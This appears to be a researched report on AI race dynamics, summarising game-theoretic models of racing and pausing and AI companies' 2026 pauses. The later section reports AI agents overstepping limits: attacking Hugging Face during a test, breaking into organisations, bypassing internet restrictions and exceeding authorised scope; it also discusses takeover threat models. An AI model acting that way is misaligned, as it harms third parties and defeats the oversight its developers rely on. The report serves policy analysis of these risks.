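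An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others. For example, if software already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress then depends on the parts AI cannot yet improve. Such a spurt could take a leader from 2.8 times ahead to 5 or 10 times ahead and keep it there until the follower had its own spurt.

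### What better AI would be good for

A leader could be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in the abilities that bring power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones because computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but not whether a diplomatic plan will work. In the near term, this will likely lead to breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that helps in every field.

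*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for general superintelligence, because an AI becomes good at solving problems by encountering them, which takes slow and expensive work in the real world. If he is right, a leader can't win by keeping its AI inside a secret data centre. It has to deploy the AI widely, which gives rivals time to notice what it can do and perhaps copy it.

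Even broad capabilities take time to spread through an economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks that something worth calling AGI has already arrived and that the world remains much the same. Local opposition can also slow the leader. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

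However, slow adoption protects rivals less against attacks. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. In cyberspace, attack and defence can both happen as fast as software runs. A state that was years from transforming its factories might already be able to break into its rival's networks, so Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest military lead could become decisive. A leader would also earn more, and could spend that money on more chips.

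Chan and colleagues also worry about power within states. Courts, legislatures and competing companies restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. A small group with secret access to the best AI might use it to win over key officials through targeted persuasion. In the longer run, a ruler who had automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people's help to seize power. The gain from being first might therefore go to a faction inside the winning country, and the country's other citizens could lose much of their influence over their government.

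They do not treat any of this as settled. Capabilities may spread to rivals and preserve the balance of power, and progress in areas that favour defenders could make the world more stable. They still want governments to prepare, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Their first priority is to have companies report how much research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve, perhaps with outside auditors working inside some of them. Between states, they recommend sharing information about incidents, agreeing on which warning signs to report and running war games.

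Some of their proposals would also make being first less valuable. They suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and giving citizens access to AI that can detect and document abuses. A faction within a country that had done these things would gain less from a lead, though a rival state would gain about as much as before.

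### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first determine nearly everything one does about AI. They object mainly because the benefits of winning are less certain than enthusiasts think, and the downsides of racing are greater.

They doubt that any particular level of AI gives its owner power over everyone one level below. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, and a lead of fifteen levels would be hard to build and keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its models. On a separate five-level scale of security, where level 5 keeps out the most determined state attackers, observers generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. States that expected to fall hopelessly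 behind might also sabotage the leader.

On the costs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- misaligned AI takes over
- whoever controls an obedient AI misuses it
- a state starts a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI
- many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse
- people gradually hand power to AI until they can't take it back

Making AI obedient addresses only the first of these. The others require laws, treaties and changes to institutions, which take more time than a race would allow.

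Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more capable one replaces it.

They illustrate the argument with payoff tables, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone until it equals the payoff for joint restraint, to reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage. States still have an incentive to race, because racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust game only when they add the benefits of cooperation to the payoff for joint restraint. Their case therefore requires a workable way to cooperate as well as a smaller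 prize. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will.

One objection is that an intelligence explosion could create a lead of fifteen levels before anyone had time to copy or steal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have an advantage. This is a good reply to a principal who fears losing control, but a much weaker one to a principal who believes its AI will obey, and principals who believe this are the ones for whom an order to stop is a real option.

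Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that a decisive advantage is uncertain, but a defender of racing could reply that a state might race to avoid a 20% chance of permanent subjection, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone. They acknowledge that theft may become harder if the leader uses its AI to improve its security. A thief would also need enough chips and skill to use what it had stolen. A leader could also use part of its lead to work on safety, which a follower could not do. A leader 23 times ahead could stop for months and still be in front, because a follower at its old pace would need a year and a half to catch up.

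The weakness in this defence is that the leader has to choose to give up some of its lead by slowing down. A leader that got in front by putting speed above everything else, and doesn't know exactly how far behind its rivals are, will find that hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the stronger case on whether winning is as valuable as its promoters claim, but they do less to reassure a state that mainly fears losing.

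### Racing for a prize that may not exist

A government acts on what it believes a lead is worth, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose it counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and the added dangers of racing as a loss of 10. It will race if it believes racing makes domination more than 10 percentage points less likely, even if the true reduction is 1 point or zero.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such a belief could cause harm by itself. Some analysts fear that a state could use AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile shield without gaps, and so make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But even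 if Fearon is right, a state that feared a first strike might be quicker to attack in a crisis.

AI also makes mistaken beliefs harder to correct. States can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests of AI capability. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could each conclude they would probably win a war. Leaders' public statements can strengthen such beliefs. In September 2026, Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A foreign government could worry that the United States will act on this claim, even without knowing whether it is true.

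Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival a reason to start, and the rival's response then seems to confirm the original fear.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If these figures showed a weak feedback loop, governments would have less reason to fear a rival's short lead and could hold back at less risk. But evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining would give every government that read it a stronger reason to race.

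## When is it rational for rivals to hold back together?

A government that fears a rival's lead has to decide whether holding back is too risky, which depends on how the rival would respond. Philosophers and economists have been building mathematical models of this decision for more than a decade. The models leave out most features of real companies and states, so their numbers are not forecasts, but they show which assumptions lead to a race and which make restraint stable.

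### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

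A team values building a successful AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ on average. The extra danger only matters if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

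*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, *s* is set to 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows. With many competitors, each team would probably lose anyway, so it has little to fear from making its own victory more dangerous. Enmity also lowers safety, while a large μ raises it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

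| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks it would not otherwise have taken. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At that level of safety, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake the leader. At maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.1 sets its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

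More teams can, however, make the outcome safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

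In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, without seeing or responding to the others' choices. Knowing how close a rival is does harm in this model. The model doesn't cover the effect of knowing whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down, because its teams can't make promises. A company that publishes how fast its research is accelerating gives its rivals both kinds of information.

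### A pause out of self-interest

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Leonard Dung, who co-wrote the case against racing described earlier, is also an author.

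Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- the capability gap (Δ), meaning how far the leading state is ahead
- the winner's advantage (*W*), which runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes all
- the cost of losing control (*C*), measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty (σ), which is low when the better-placed state will almost certainly win and high when the result is closer to a lottery

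A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe gives both states −*C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

The 15% is a judgement, although Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

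Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four situations, which the paper calls "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses whatever the other does.
- **Preemption:** both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, as in the trust game described earlier.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

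The cost of losing control largely decides between them. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

where *q* is its chance of losing if both make the same choice (the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). Suppose the two are level, so that *q* is one half, the winner takes all, and σ is 0.1. The threshold is then about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state pauses even though its rival races, and here that is about 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, above 8.9 both pause, and between the two they are in the Trust world.

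The second threshold is so high because pausing alone achieves little. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while reducing the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. A state would accept that trade only if it considered a catastrophe extremely bad.

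Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also helps, because neither state can be sure that sprinting will win the race. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In an uneven race, the two states become willing to pause at different values of *C*. If one state leads by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, then once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard matches a pause only once *C* exceeds about 3.6, because racing is its only good chance of winning. Between those values the states are in the Subversion world, and only the laggard still needs to be persuaded to pause.

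The Trust world is close to the view in Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. *Who's Driving?* also treats the race as a matter of trust. Roussel and colleagues are more cautious, because in their model trust helps only within a range. In the example with level states, two governments that each put *C* at 1 would race even if each fully trusted the other to pause.

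They admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. This is weak evidence of what governments would sacrifice now, because the government actions they list date from October 2023 to May 2024, and they accept that concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy.

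The model also favors pausing by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. A government that thought each year of waiting would lead to more deaths, by postponing cures, would need a higher *C* before it paused. The model also uses a single number, 0.15, to set both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by it. AI-driven research could give far more speed for the same danger, which would make racing more tempting.

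*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, players race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. To see how this can happen, suppose a state is sure that its rival will race, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one of them races or both do. The state then faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whatever it chooses, so only the prize affects its decision. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one side's restraint reduces the danger when the other side carries on. If restraint reduces the danger substantially, a bad enough outcome will deter a self-interested state from racing. If it doesn't, fear of catastrophe can support a joint pause but gives neither state a reason to pause alone.

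### Racing and pacing over time

Real rivals can speed up, slow down and react to one another over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, and ask when the firms would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

Each firm's speed lies between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. While the leader is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, generally rises with the leader's distance above the threshold.

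Before any disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Both are positive, and α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always move at top speed, with pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold move at speed *g* so that they never go above the threshold. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it.

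The hazard can change as a race goes on, so the effective hazard summarizes it in one number. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm as racing under the actual, changing hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possibilities.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
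| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Each racing firm moves faster by 1 − *g*, which raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, but its rival's extra speed lowers it by (1 − *g*)β. If the hazard is smaller than the net gain, (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms would rather race together than pace together. In that case they face no dilemma, and helping them trust each other would not change their choice.

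The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If this firm leads and slows to the safe speed, it loses the full (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. The firm is better off slowing down only if the hazard it avoids is larger than this loss.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9. For two level firms at the threshold, and measured against their current profit, the values are:

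- pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Each firm is about 16% better off if both pace. Yet racing is also stable, because a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a firm that has a small lead and starts at the threshold, in a version of the model where the risk grows with distance but the effective hazard is still 0.9. If the firm slows down while its rival always races, its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. By slowing down, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead.

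These firms are in the trust game described in the first section. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can keep them at the better outcome, provided each can see the other's progress. Both firms pace unless one of them stops, after which both race forever.

Stronger rivalry unexpectedly widens the range of risk in which the outcome depends on trust. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that a rival's progress hurts more, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper cutoff stays the same. The lower cutoff falls because each firm now loses more to the other's progress when both race, so they prefer joint pacing at a lower level of risk.

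Faster safety progress helps more straightforwardly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer stable at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing firms then give up less growth, so they have less to gain by breaking away. Spending on safety research could therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as make the technology safer.

The firms must also start holding back early. If they have already passed the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but they stop growing and remain in danger while they wait. With the numbers above and no firm ahead, pausing is worth it only if safety catches up in less than about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they do better by continuing to race, even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster.

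A firm in this model counts a disaster only as the loss of its own profits. If the effective hazard is 0.4, both firms race willingly, although the public might want them to pace because it would lose much more than profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted the public's losses. Otherwise, they would slow down only if an outside rule required it or if something like legal liability made disasters cost them more.

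### When rivals cannot see the newest models

So far, each firm could see the other's progress immediately. In reality, companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. A firm sees only what its rival has deployed, so the rival can break a promise to pace unnoticed for *L* units of time. By then, the rival has built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the firm can't close even by racing.

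With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula for the value of a secret breach becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

The first term covers the time before the rival notices, when the cheating firm races and its rival still paces. The second covers the open race that follows. If the rival notices at once (*L* = 0), the breach is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, the same as an ordinary race. If the rival never notices, it is worth 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than the 0.400 from pacing. Breaching and pacing are worth the same when *L* is about 0.61, so pacing is stable only if rivals discover a breach within that time.

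The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger.

| Constant hazard | Value of racing (pacing is worth 0.400) | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | any |

In the middle rows, the firms agree that joint pacing is better than racing, but they can sustain it only if each would discover quickly enough that the other had cheated. If detection takes too long, only racing is stable, and the trust game in effect becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

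The time unit is abstract. If it were a year, firms with a discount rate of 3 would value a dollar of profit a year from now at about five cents, far less than real companies would. More patient firms could tolerate longer secrecy. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag from 0.61 to about 1.4.

Firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh mention one way to do this, which is to have outside evaluators such as METR work inside a company. An evaluator who reported a new internal model before its release would shorten the lag. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge is dangerous in a single-move race, where a team can use it to decide when to gamble. In a repeated race, firms can react to what they learn, so the same knowledge can deter cheating.

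The model assumes that hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. This fits AI-driven AI research poorly, because a hidden AI model can speed up work on its successor and can be dangerous before deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. The speed-up would make secrecy more tempting than the table suggests, while the danger would make it less tempting.

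Openness can also backfire. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while its rival carries on and adds to the danger. When this delay is long enough, racing for ever becomes one of the stable outcomes, and it is certain to end in disaster. When the delay is short, every race ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped.

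The same paper also considers firms that each think the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With a middling amount, either stopping at once or racing to disaster can be stable. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make stopping at once unstable, because a firm then loses little by waiting for the other. Even faster detection makes it stable again. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore leave rivals worse off.

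### If research speeds itself up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes two players, a safety threshold that neither can speed up or slow down, and a fixed top speed. A third company or state could race while the other two paced. Firms might put the chips they save by pacing into safety research, which would raise *g* and reduce what they give up by holding back. The fixed top speed is the most important of these assumptions for AI-driven research, whose main attraction is that progress may allow faster progress.

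This example is an inference from the model, not one of its results. Suppose a firm that cheats uses its hidden models to speed up its research, so that it moves at speed 1.5 instead of 1 until its rival notices, after which both race at 1. If everything else in the example stays the same, the longest detection lag at which pacing still holds falls from about 0.61 to about 0.12. The cheating firm gains more in each week of secrecy, so the rival has to notice much sooner.

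Recursive gains could undermine pacing even without secrecy. If the top speed doubled for both firms, each would give up much more growth to stay safe, and the cutoffs would rise from 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 3.0. At a hazard of 0.9, where both racing and pacing had been stable, only racing would be stable.

The danger might grow as well. Firms that move faster exceed the safety threshold by more, though AI could also speed up safety research. If the top speed, the speed of safety progress and the hazard all doubled, the hazard would be in the same place relative to the cutoffs. Recursive gains therefore weaken the case for restraint if they raise the rewards of research faster than its dangers. A firm that expected to lose control of a rapidly improving AI would conclude that the same acceleration strengthens the case for restraint.

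*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between two countries holds only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. This window shrinks as development continues, so the countries need closer monitoring, which eventually becomes more of a burden than they will accept. Cooperation can therefore break down before the country that is behind has caught up. The window closes sooner when the two countries are more alike.

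### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies ("labs") as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that by the end of this period, the same chips produce research ten times as fast as at the beginning. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout.

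In the main scenario, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on this research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, the share falls to 0.06%, nearly a halt. The period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule can add at most a year's delay, the chance is 47%.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For labs acting together, waiting costs only the delay in their profits, which he sets at 0.25% a month. For *N* labs acting separately, the requirement is

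*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is that 0.25%, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the main scenario, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which corresponds to a κ of 0.075, and π is one half. With three labs the requirement is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times as strict as under the common rule. Each lab bears the whole cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the danger it removes, and it also risks losing the prize.

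If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Someone who cares mainly about the danger might think that well worth it. But the lab that holds back gives up most of its chance of leading the market, while the others get both the lower risk and better odds of winning.

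In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. This result is less favorable to cooperation than the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, largely because Gan's labs choose only once and can't respond to a broken promise, which he lists as a limit of his model. He also chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition makes labs race that hard.

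Gan also considers what happens if labs immediately publish every finding that advances AI. No lab can then get ahead, and since each lab's research moves all of them forward, each takes the full danger into account. In the model, they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan calls this an ideal. If labs published late or kept some research to themselves, part of the race would return. Foreign rivals could also read everything the labs published.

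The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan's results depend heavily on it. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing is still faster than following the common rule, but the rule now lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs settle on the 50% share. He cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are only 5% to 10%, although these don't assume a race at full speed, as his figure does. Two governments could accept his whole argument and still disagree about whether a pause is worthwhile if one starts from 75% and the other from 5%.

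## What have AI companies done when restraint could cost them their position?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic then dropped the pledge and rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

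There is a case for the change. If several companies are about equally advanced, one that pauses may just lose its customers and researchers to the others, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep has little value. But under the new condition, Anthropic doesn't have to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is when the leader takes the fewest safety precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

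Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held something back several times during 2026.

| When | What the company did | What prompted it | How long | Did it depend on rivals? | Did it limit AI-driven AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | Danger to the public | About four months | No | Not directly |
| June | Anthropic called for an industry slowdown | Forecast of recursive self-improvement | No dates | Yes | Only if rivals had joined |
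| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No | Indirectly, by delaying better models |
| August | Anthropic paused some tests and riskier training | Followed break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | No | Indirectly |
| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its top models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Until OpenAI trusted its safeguards | No | Yes |
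| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | No new date | No | Not directly |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | No | Partly |
| November | Anthropic adopted a waiting period | Risk of full recursive self-improvement | 14 days per frontier model | No | Yes |
| November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | No end date | No | Not directly |

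### Pauses after something went wrong

Mythos had the longest of these delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who distrusts Anthropic's motives, recounts the statement. If Amodei is right, Anthropic gave up a good part of its lead without any agreement with its rivals, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict. However, a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it in its own research, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's revenue more than it slowed its research.

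Anthropic's June call for a slowdown committed it to much less. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did too, so it would not have to slow down if even one refused.

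In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its central demand that government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and the letter did not bind any company.

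OpenAI had more urgent reasons to stop. On July 20 it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had since paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) also attributed the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. For two weeks OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company said in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Six days later, it began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

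OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had reached an outside chatbot during training on September 20. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives a similar cause, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Stopping tool use matters for AI-driven research because a model without tools can't run code or experiments. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

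Anthropic had similar trouble and disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But in most of these cases the company's own AI had just done something alarming, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop them. An AI that reliably followed instructions would cause fewer such alarms, so the company directing it would have to hold back while everything seemed to be going well. The events of the summer provide little evidence about whether a company would do that.

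### Amodei's September plan

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents might behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

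When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would do with the time: fix weaknesses in monitoring and containment, study alignment and what happens inside models, and develop tests that a capable model can't evade.

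His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a testing gate for frontier models in July, according to Tech Trenches. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more doubtful. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.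 He may have meant that companies can judge for themselves when to wait. That works for dangers a company can see in its own model, but it doesn't help a company that wants to wait longer and fears what its rivals will do in the meantime.

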